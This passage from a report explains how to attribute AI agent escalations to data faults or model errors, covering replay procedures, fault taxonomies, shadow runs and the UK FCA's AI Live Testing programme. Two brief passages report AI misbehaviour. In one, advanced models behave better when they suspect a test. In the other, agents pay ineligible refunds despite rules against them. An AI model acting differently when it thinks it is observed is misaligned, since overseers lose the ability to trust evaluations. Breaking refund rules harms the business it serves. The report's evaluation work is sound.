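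An agent that asks for help when it receives a blank delivery date has behaved sensibly. The shop should still record an infrastructure fault, because the supervisor would not have been needed if the date had arrived. The label "correct escalation" is best kept for cases that would need a person even if the infrastructure had worked.

Missing information is harder to classify. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists "insufficient context" as a type of reasoning failure, but a data feed may have dropped a record, or the agent may never have asked for it. In 17 of the 33 failed runs that Canale and Soulis collected from tasks with images, the agent never opened an attachment. The images were available and the tool for viewing them worked, so these were model errors.

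### The procedure

1. Preserve what the agent saw. The log should contain the text that actually reached the model, which may differ from the text the software was supposed to send. It should also show whether the model answered at all. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulated supply chain in which AI models place orders, the software treated a failed call to a model as an order of zero and logged it as a rule violation. That happened in 22 of 288 calls to DeepSeek's model. Eight calls to another model, Luna, failed because they exceeded the account's limit of 20 requests a minute. Cases in which the agent never decided anything need a count of their own.

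2. Compare the agent's input with the source system as it stood at that moment. Today's record won't do, since staff may have filled in the delivery date afterwards. If the date was missing from the source too, the problem lies with whoever enters it. If the source had the date, the feed lost it. Neither finding proves that the blank caused the escalation, because the agent may not have used that field.

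3. Replay the case several times without changing anything. Hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because the provider's hardware processes requests in varying batches. The tools should return their recorded replies. If the agent asks for something it didn't ask for originally, engineers will need a copy of the database from that time.

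4. Repair one input or tool and replay from the same point. In the refund case, engineers would restore the delivery date and leave everything else alone. The repair works only if the agent reaches a decision that a reviewer accepts. An agent that stops escalating and pays the wrong customer hasn't improved. The JPEG test on the kidney model was a replay of this kind.

5. Put the faulty input back and change the decision-maker. This can be a different model or an expert who sees exactly what the agent saw and can't ring the warehouse. The expert should also name the rule behind the decision. If no written rule supports it, experience has filled a gap in the policy, and the agent wasn't at fault. A second model is cheaper than an expert, but it may simply be more willing to act alone.

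6. If neither change works, try both together. A blank date and a miscounted deadline may each be enough to cause an escalation, in which case repairing only one achieves nothing. Two supervisors should then decide the remaining cases separately, using the full record and the written rules. If both say a person has to decide, the escalation was correct. If they disagree or can't find a rule, the policy needs work.

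*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history should continue the same agent from the same restored state, with only that part changed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a shorter test that suits escalations, because each is a single decision. The test keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits what the model sees and compares repeated answers to the original and edited versions. Rerunning the whole task takes more compute and can be harder to interpret, because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

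Canale and Soulis's simulated shop always responds in the same way, so they could confirm that every recorded tool reply came back identical before they changed anything. Few real companies can restore their systems so exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) also notes that matching observations don't show that a repair works, so even a perfect restoration is only the starting point. If computing time is the suspected fault, as it was for one of the air traffic agents, the repaired replay should lift the time limit and change nothing else.

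### A worked example with 120 escalations

Suppose the shop puts 120 escalations from its shadow run through this procedure. The numbers are invented.

| Which change removes the escalation? | Escalations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Only repairing the data or tool | 54 | 45% |
| Only changing the decision-maker | 24 | 20% |
| Either change alone | 18 | 15% |
| Neither change | 24 | 20% |

The 54 escalations came from infrastructure faults, and the 24 in the second row came from model errors. The 18 depended on both. In these cases, the order record might show a delivery date before the order date. Correcting the date solves the problem, and so does a decision-maker who notices that the date is impossible.

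The infrastructure share lies between 45%, if the shop counts all 18 as model errors, and 60% (72 out of 120), if it counts them all as infrastructure faults. The model share lies between 20% and 35%.

Jaineet Shah explains why adding up the effects of the two changes overcounts failures that need two causes. Removing either cause prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the total comes to twice the number of failures. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, avoids this by averaging over the possible orders of the changes. Whichever change the shop makes first, correcting the date or changing the model, gets all the credit, and the second adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each receives half, or 9 of the 18 cases. The infrastructure share becomes 52.5% and the model share 27.5%.

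In an artificial test with two equal causes, Shah's software attributed 0.44 and 0.45 to them, out of a true total of 0.91. That shows the arithmetic works when the tester set the causes, but the software hasn't been shown to work on real tools with side effects. Assigning about half the blame to each cause also doesn't show an engineer what to repair, so the split is more useful for a summary than for planning work.

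If making both changes together doesn't help the last 24 either, they go to the policy review. The shop shouldn't count them as model errors just because the data was sound.

The 45% to 60% range covers only the uncertainty from the disputed cases. If the 120 escalations are independent, the 45% figure has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 54%. The interval would be wider if 40 of the 54 escalations behind that figure came from one afternoon when the order database was failing. The sample also leaves out every case in which bad data led the agent to make a confident wrong decision instead of escalating.

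### Escalations that vanish on an unchanged rerun

These shares assume that the escalations would have happened again if nobody had changed anything. Suppose that 12 of the 120 disappear when the team replays them unchanged. If those 12 were one-off events, they would disappear in almost any replay, so they would all fall in the group of 18. That would leave only six cases that either repair could fix. The infrastructure range would narrow to 45–50% and the model range to 20–25%, and the team would attribute 10% of escalations to inconsistent behaviour by the agent.

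The damage is harder to undo if every escalation has a 10% chance of vanishing on any replay. A case that neither change can fix then has a 1 − 0.9² = 19% chance of seeming to be fixed by at least one of them. Some policy problems would end up in the first three rows of the table, and some pure infrastructure faults would seem fixable by either change.

Chance recoveries can be much more common than that. The agents that Canale and Soulis tested failed 124 tasks on the first attempt for reasons other than a crash or a step limit. Each agent then tried twice more, and only 78 of the failures recurred at least once. The researchers dropped another 16 because unchanged replays succeeded too often, leaving 62, half of the original failures.

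Even among those 62, unchanged replays succeeded 27.7% of the time from a randomly chosen step. They succeeded only 3.5% of the time from the agent's first irreversible action, such as a refund or an e-mail, although the researchers had selected the cases partly for failing there. The unchanged replay should therefore start from the same step as the repaired one. In one 44-step run, unchanged replays succeeded in none of five attempts from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five replays with it failed. That is worse than the unchanged replays from step 42, but a comparison with those from step 34 would have shown no difference.

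Repeating replays helps distinguish repairs from chance successes. *VERSE* (2026), which tests repairs to coding agents, counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. The shop could replay each version five times and require at least four successes. If an escalation has a 27.7% chance of vanishing without a repair, a useless repair would pass this test only about 2.3% of the time, but a genuine repair that works 70% of the time would pass only 53% of the time. Running five replays each of the unchanged case, the case with repaired input and the case with a new decision-maker would take 1,800 replays for 120 escalations. That is manageable if the new decision-maker is a second model, but not if it is a human expert, who would also remember the case.

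### What the published schemes counted

Three recent papers offer ready-made categories for such faults, but none measures the causes of live escalations.

In Context2Agent Bench, Devanathan and colleagues compare each failed check with a list of causes in a fixed order and stop at the first that applies. If the test sandbox timed out or the model's provider had an outage, they rerun the ticket and don't count the fault. If the support agent didn't start, exceeded its prompt limit or lacked a necessary rule, they attribute the failure to the AI model that built it. If the agent had all the rules but missed a customer detail, crashed or left the ticket in the wrong state, they attribute the failure to the agent itself.

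This makes the labels consistent, but the order of the questions partly determines the result. If the shop asked about infrastructure first, it would count all 18 disputed escalations as infrastructure, and the infrastructure share would be 60%. If it asked about the model first, the share would be 45%. The method also doesn't replay tickets, so it can establish that a rule was missing but not that adding the rule would have prevented the escalation.

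The benchmark covers 668 simulated tickets and 15,571 conversations, all handled by support agents running on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In most of the failed checks, the agent had the rule it needed. The results can't be used to estimate what share of failures came from infrastructure, because the researchers removed infrastructure faults before counting.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined software repairs rather than conversations. The researchers drew 385 faults from 13,602 resolved bug reports and code changes in 40 popular Python projects on GitHub, and sorted them by type, symptom and root cause. The most common root cause was a data schema mismatch, in which two components expect data in different formats, at 28.0%. Dependency drift, in which a change to an outside library breaks the agent's software, was second at 21.9%. These percentages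 are based on the 361 faults counted in the paper's table of root causes, not all 385.

The study's 28% figure for mismatched formats doesn't predict what share of a shop's escalations they would cause. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from finished applications, and most of the rest came from the frameworks and libraries that developers build with. At least 60 were build or installation errors, which would normally stop an agent before it reached a customer. The sample probably also contains too few model errors, because a project's maintainers can repair a faulty parser but not another company's model.

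The study is more useful as a guide to where engineers should look. Dependency drift caused 26 of the 28 installation errors, so an installation error is a strong sign of drift. Half of the 24 cases of odd agent behaviour, such as repeating steps or losing track of a conversation, came from the software that stores the agent's state, though an engineer who saw only the behaviour might well have blamed the model.

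*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures by the system layer they affect, so that each reaches the team that owns it. The six classes are model drift, infrastructure, integration, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. Bajaj applied them to 36 public incidents from sources such as court documents and company reports, and to 14 composites based on anonymised patterns from businesses. Infrastructure accounts for 4 of the public incidents and integration for 10. The operational class, which includes alerts that reach the wrong team or nobody, contains only composites. The collection therefore can't show how often escalations break down, and its public cases lean towards failures serious enough to reach a court or regulator.

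A second person labelled 20 of the public incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all of them. This is encouraging, but the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 14%, and the check didn't cover the operational class. In two ambiguous incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, and both labellers classed these as compliance failures because of the consequences. Labelling by consequence helps a company decide whether to involve its lawyers, but it gives engineers little help in working out what to repair.

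The three schemes would probably classify the renamed delivery-date field differently. Under the Context2Agent rules, it would be an agent failure, because the agent had the right policy and no service timed out. Shah and colleagues would class it as a data schema mismatch. Under Bajaj's classes, it would be an integration failure, or a compliance failure if the refused refund broke consumer law.

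### Whether the agent should have noticed

Some people would side with the Context2Agent rules here, arguing that a good clerk would look into a blank delivery date on an order that had plainly arrived, and that a capable agent should do the same. On this view, many faults attributed to the infrastructure are model errors.

The expert replay partly tests this objection. If an expert with the same faulty record spots the problem, the agent had enough information to spot it too. If the record gives a believable date that is three days wrong, the expert will probably miss it as well, and a more capable model wouldn't help. In the worked example, the objection applies to the 18 cases that either change could fix, but not to the 54 in which a new decision-maker made no difference. A stronger expert or model could move some cases from the 54 to the 18, so the division will change as models improve.

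Whether an escalation is attributed to the infrastructure or the model also depends on what the designers expect the agent to handle. In later stages of Context2Agent Bench, the ticketing system is set to reject some of the agent's changes for a short time, and failing to cope counts against the agent. An unplanned outage at the model's provider may cause the agent much the same difficulty, but it leads only to a rerun.

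The same uncertainty arose in *MANGO Arena* after the first round of tests. DeepSeek's model failed seven more times, each time using all 12,000 tokens it was allowed on hidden reasoning and giving no answer. The test software set the limit, but the prompts were ordinary. According to the paper, a higher limit is unlikely to fix the problem, so model error is the better label.

In disputed cases, the most practical rule is to label the escalation according to the reliable repair that takes the least work. Suppose that correcting the date field takes an engineer two days and removes all 18 escalations in repeated replays. Writing new instructions for the agent takes an hour but removes only 11, and the shop then has to retest the agent on its other work. Correcting the date field is the better repair, so the shop should record an infrastructure fault. If the bad dates came from forty couriers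 whose systems the shop couldn't change, teaching the agent to check the dates might take less work.

Existing evidence often favours repairs outside the model. In the database tests described earlier, warning agents about a faulty count barely helped, while withholding the count nearly eliminated wrong answers. In a similar example from Context2Agent Bench, airline customers politely asked for money they weren't eligible for. Roughly nine in ten agents paid them, even when the agents had the rule against it. Most of the few that refused were designed to work through a list of conditions first. The agent was at fault under the benchmark's rules, but a check inside the refund tool would probably be the most reliable repair.

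The easiest repair can also introduce new errors. Telling the agent to treat every blank date as within the deadline would remove escalations, but the shop would start paying for late returns. Before accepting a repair, the team should replay a sample of cases the agent already handled correctly and check that it still gets them right.

### Who chooses the label

A rule based on repairs identifies who does the work, but not who was at fault. If a supplier's model ignores impossible dates and the shop adds a check, the shop has done the work of getting around the supplier's defect. The records should therefore keep the cause and the chosen repair in separate fields.

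The supplier and the shop each have reasons to prefer one label, and either can apply it to the disputed cases without falsifying a log. Suppose the contract gives the shop a refund if model errors cause more than 25% of escalations. The supplier assigns the 18 disputed cases to the shop's data, reports 20% and owes nothing. The shop's operations team, which has its own reliability target, assigns them to the model and reports 35%. An even split gives 27.5%, which would still trigger the refund.

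Rules for excluding cases can be abused in the same way. A benchmark can reasonably leave out provider outages when it compares models. But a supplier that applied the same rule to live service could remove many of its own failures from the score, even though customers who waited through the outages got no answer.

Before the shadow run starts, the shop and the supplier should agree on the order of the questions, the number of replays and how to treat disputed cases. Someone with no stake in the refund should run the replays on a random sample. The report should give all four counts from the table and the number of escalations that vanished when replayed unchanged, so that readers can see how much depends on the 18.

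An internal dispute about whether the infrastructure or the model caused an error doesn't reduce what a company owes its customers. Bajaj writes that an Air Canada chatbot told a passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of a check against the policy database, though the false answer could also count as a model error. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable, and the passenger didn't have to prove which explanation was right.

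The UK Post Office's Horizon system shows how much harm wrong attribution can do. Horizon was accounting software, not AI, although Bajaj groups it with AI failures. It produced false discrepancies in branch accounts, and the checks on those accounts relied on its output being true. The Post Office blamed the people running the branches, and more than 700 of them were wrongly prosecuted. Staff who appear to be at fault in an agent's log should be able to see the original records and ask for a replay, and neither the supplier nor the operations team should hold the only copy of those records.

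## What a shadow run cannot show, and live testing in UK finance

A shadow run can't show how customers would have responded to the agent, because they never hear from it. Its logs and replays can explain only what the agent did with the cases it received.

In the earlier example of the customer with the cracked kettle lid, the clerk apologises and asks for a photo. In its hidden draft, the agent tells the customer to "provide photographic evidence so that we can assess the validity of your claim". The log records both as a request for a photograph. The customer sends the clerk a picture, and the software resets the agent to the real conversation. The agent then proposes a full refund, as the clerk does. When the customer asks whether to post the kettle back, both answer no, so the agent has matched the clerk on all three steps.

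If the agent's draft had gone out, some customers would have taken offence and threatened to sue, and their cases would have gone to a supervisor. State divergence normally appears in the log as a step where the two decisions differ. Here the decisions are identical, and only the wording would have changed the conversation. If 5% of customers reacted this way, an agent with a perfect score would cause 50 complaints in 1,000 such requests. A reviewer who read the drafts might dislike the tone but could only guess how many customers would react this way.

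### What happens only after the agent acts

Actions that change records set off other events. A refund may cancel delivery of a replacement kettle that is already on a van, or prompt the accounts software to close the order. A live agent would find those changes the next time it opened the account, but in a shadow run it finds only the results of the clerk's actions. Its escalations also go unanswered unless the company staffs a test queue.

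Staff may work differently once they can see the agent's drafts. Suppose 95% of drafts are right, and a clerk who reads them carefully corrects four in five of the wrong ones without spoiling any right ones, so that 99% of replies are right. After a month of good drafts, the same clerk may skim them and correct only one in five of the wrong ones, which lowers the figure to 96%. A shadow run can measure the accuracy of the drafts but not how many errors the clerk will catch. A live pilot can measure both if the shop puts a few deliberately wrong drafts in the clerk's queue and blocks them from reaching customers.

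The mix of customers can change too. People who wouldn't wait two days for an answer about a £6 part may write in if they can get one within a minute. If requests rose from 1,000 to 1,300 a week and the escalation rate stayed at 8%, supervisors would receive 104 cases a week instead of 80. The rate might also change, since the new customers would bring different problems.

An agent's earlier decisions also affect its later cases. If it pays small claims without asking for a photo, dishonest customers will eventually notice and claim more often. During a shadow run, the clerk still asks for the photo, so those customers don't change their behaviour, and the agent's policy looks cheaper than it would be in live use.

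Advanced models may also suspect that they are in a test, as the UK AI Security Institute reported of one recent model in December 2026, and may then behave better than they would in service. A shadow run could raise or lower this suspicion. Real e-mails, with their typing errors and half-finished threads, look less like a test than invented ones. But the gateway's false confirmations may reveal the test, for example if the agent receives confirmation of a £38 refund, opens the account again and finds no refund. None of the shadow runs described so far measured either effect, and the hospital models couldn't have suspected anything. Engineers could investigate by replaying the same cases with and without the refund in the record and comparing the agent's decisions.

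### The regulator's sandbox and its live programme

A firm has to let its system reach customers to see how they react. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial services, runs one programme for firms at that stage and another for firms still experimenting. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, from January 2026, describes both.

The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power, synthetic data and technical support early in a product's development, along with enriched data sets and AI tools, according to FOW (2026). AI Live Testing is for firms with a mature proof of concept (a working version that shows the idea is feasible). It supports them while they deploy the system to real customers under agreed controls, so it is a live pilot rather than shadow mode.

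| | Supercharged Sandbox | Shadow run | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Synthetic or enriched | Current records | Current records |
| Who receives the output | Nobody outside the test | Nobody outside the test | Real customers |
| Customers' replies | None, or simulated | Replies to staff only | Replies to the system |

A firm may enter AI Live Testing without doing a shadow run first. The FCA asks for "some pre-deployment testing" but doesn't specify a method, so sandbox results could in principle be enough.

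Applicants must offer financial products, or supply AI models that matter to financial markets. Their use of AI must be material to financial services, so a tool for human resources or marketing may not qualify. The use should also support the FCA's objectives and have the potential to help the UK economy grow. If the activity needs FCA authorisation, the firm should normally have it already.

Firms must also show that they have plans to deploy within a few months, a list of the risks specific to their system, and a way to test the system against those risks in live use. They must show that AI governance principles influenced the design, and agree to share their findings with the FCA and Advai, a London company that provides the programme's technical support. A panel drawn from across the FCA then chooses among the eligible firms. It looks for a mix of large and small firms, and considers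 how innovative each use is and what it might do for consumers and markets.

Participation has three phases. In the discovery phase, the firm and the FCA discuss the system's purpose, architecture, oversight, security and main risks. The second phase, framework validation, examines whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks. In the third, the firm deploys the system and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures, and the findings go to a joint evaluation. The FCA can ask for monitoring data, and can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time.

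Ed Towers, who runs the FCA's advanced analytics and data science unit, explains in *AI Live Testing* (2026) that the programme tests the whole system, including human oversight and the controls on inputs and outputs, not just the model.

Monitoring against an agreed list can still miss problems nobody listed, such as the kettle agent's rude wording. Some respondents quoted in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) wanted firms to monitor outcomes more broadly, including which customers the system accepts, refuses or flags, and why. Firms would then investigate a rise in refusals even if nobody had predicted its cause.

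### Two cohorts and no evaluation yet

The FCA (2025) named seven firms in the first cohort: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Their uses included debt resolution, financial advice, complaints handling and help with spending and saving decisions. They joined in October 2025 and tested their systems for roughly six months, according to Retail Banker International (2026).

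The second cohort has eight firms: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows, which is taking part for a second time. The FCA (2026) lists their uses as agentic payments, anti-money-laundering detection, customer identity checks, credit score insights and support for investment decisions. Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year.

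In agentic payments, an agent makes payments for someone. Because a shadow run hides the agent's outputs from the customer, it can record that the agent would have paid a £60 bill, but not that the customer would have failed to recognise the payment and disputed it a week later.

In anti-money-laundering checks, a shadow run may not show how many of the system's flags are correct, because staff may not have investigated every transfer it flags. Suppose a system in shadow mode flags 200 transfers. Staff had independently investigated 120 of these and found 30 suspicious. Nobody looked into the other 80, so the share of correct flags could be anywhere from 15% (30 of 200) to 55% (110 of 200). In a live pilot, investigators could examine all 200, but they still wouldn't learn about laundering that neither they nor the system had flagged.

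The FCA now expects to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing in the first quarter of 2027 instead of towards the end of 2026, so the programme's value is not yet established. Even good results should be interpreted cautiously, because the FCA selects firms that are already well prepared. If all 15 places led to deployments and none seriously harmed customers, the true rate of serious harm among similar deployments could still be as high as 18%.

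Respondents to the earlier consultation strongly supported live testing, but their support can't replace an evaluation. Of the 67 responses, 52 came from organisations that the FCA doesn't regulate, including AI companies and consultancies that might gain business from live testing. Advai was one of the respondents.

The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), the report on good and poor practice that it had promised for 2026, on 19 October and updated it on 1 December. Its examples come from supervision, contact with industry, and programmes including the Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing. They can help a firm design its controls, but they are not an evaluation of either programme.

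Lawyers differ on how useful the report is. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes it as guidance on applying existing rules to AI, covering the treatment of consumers (especially vulnerable ones), governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises companies to compare their own uses of AI with the examples and prepare for closer supervision. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Six days after that article, the FCA published its expectations for agentic AI in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

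### Objections to shadow runs

A shadow run adds to the cost of staff time but doesn't double it, because the clerks would be doing the work anyway. If clerks spend 12 minutes on each of 1,000 requests, they work 200 hours. A supervisor who spends 10 minutes on each of 80 disagreements and 100 sampled agreements adds 30 hours, or 15%. Engineers and computing cost extra. Respondents to the FCA also complained about the cost of validating models and the difficulty of connecting AI to older systems. Much of the connection work is needed for a launch anyway, so the company wastes it only if it abandons the agent.

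Delaying the launch can cost more than operating the shadow run. If the agent would save £8,000 a month, a two-month run gives up £16,000 of savings and might cost £6,000 to operate, a total of £22,000. The run is worthwhile if it has more than a 22% chance of preventing a £100,000 loss from a hidden fault after a full launch. That is plausible for an agent with untested data feeds, but much less so for a small change to one that has worked for a year. Towers warns of "perpetual pilots", and a shadow run with no end date could easily become one. The company should therefore set the length and the conditions for launch before the run starts.

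Privacy is a stronger objection. The log is a second collection of customers' messages and records, and the model's supplier may hold part of it. Data protection law applies to these copies too. Some respondents to the FCA wanted more use of synthetic data, which would protect customers but would lack the blank dates and duplicate accounts that a shadow run is meant to find. A better approach is to give the agent only the fields it needs, restrict access to the log and delete it on a fixed date. If a case is deleted too early, though, engineers can't replay it and staff can't use it to defend themselves. The shop could delete routine cases after a month and keep disputed ones until it has settled them.

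Customers also don't benefit directly from a test that uses their records, and many won't know about it. Consent is only one of the legal grounds for processing personal data in the UK, so a firm may not always need it. Asking everyone for consent could skew the sample, as it can in a hospital trial, so a clear notice with a way to opt out seems a reasonable compromise if the outputs can't affect anyone.

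Hiding an output that could have helped someone is harder to justify. If a bank's log contains a correct warning that a thief is emptying a customer's account, hiding the warning has cost that customer money. The bank could have someone outside the comparison read urgent alerts and act on them. It would then need to mark those cases in the results, since the hidden system had influenced them.

The last worry is that a short, quiet run gives false confidence. If courier strikes happen at random, on average once every three months, a four-week shadow run has about a 74% chance of missing them. A longer run helps but adds to the delay. The report on the run should give the upper bound on the failure rate and list the important events that didn't occur, so that the shop can test them in a sandbox.

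### When a small live pilot teaches more

A small live pilot is more informative than a longer shadow run when the main uncertainty is how people will react. To run one, the company must be able to undo each action easily and notice mistakes quickly. Refunds under £20 are a good candidate for a pilot once a shadow run has shown that the data feeds and look-ups work.

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the agent's wording doubles the complaint rate from 4% to 8%. It would need to randomly assign about 550 customers to the agent and 550 to clerks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the agent handled 5% of 50,000 requests a year, reaching 550 customers would take about 11 weeks. The shop could not answer the question with a shadow run of any length. With each refund below £20 and one refund per customer, the shop would pay out less than £11,000 even if every refund was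 wrong.

Keeping the pilot small slows the losses from a fault but doesn't limit them by itself. If nobody notices the fault until the fiftieth wrong refund, the shop pays out fifty wrong refunds whether the agent handles 5% of requests or all of them, though at 5% this takes 20 times as long. The pilot is safer if staff check each case soon after the agent closes it, or if the payment service enforces a limit on total refunds.

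Some mistakes are hard to reverse even when they affect few customers. The shop can correct a wrongly refused refund the next day, but a customer who has sold investments or missed a loan payment on an agent's advice may be unable to undo the harm. The FCA expects firms in AI Live Testing to have safeguards and a plan for dealing with harm. For debt or investment advice, a longer shadow run is worth the delay, and a qualified adviser should approve every message in the first live stage. The firm would then need to check that advisers were still reading the drafts carefully.
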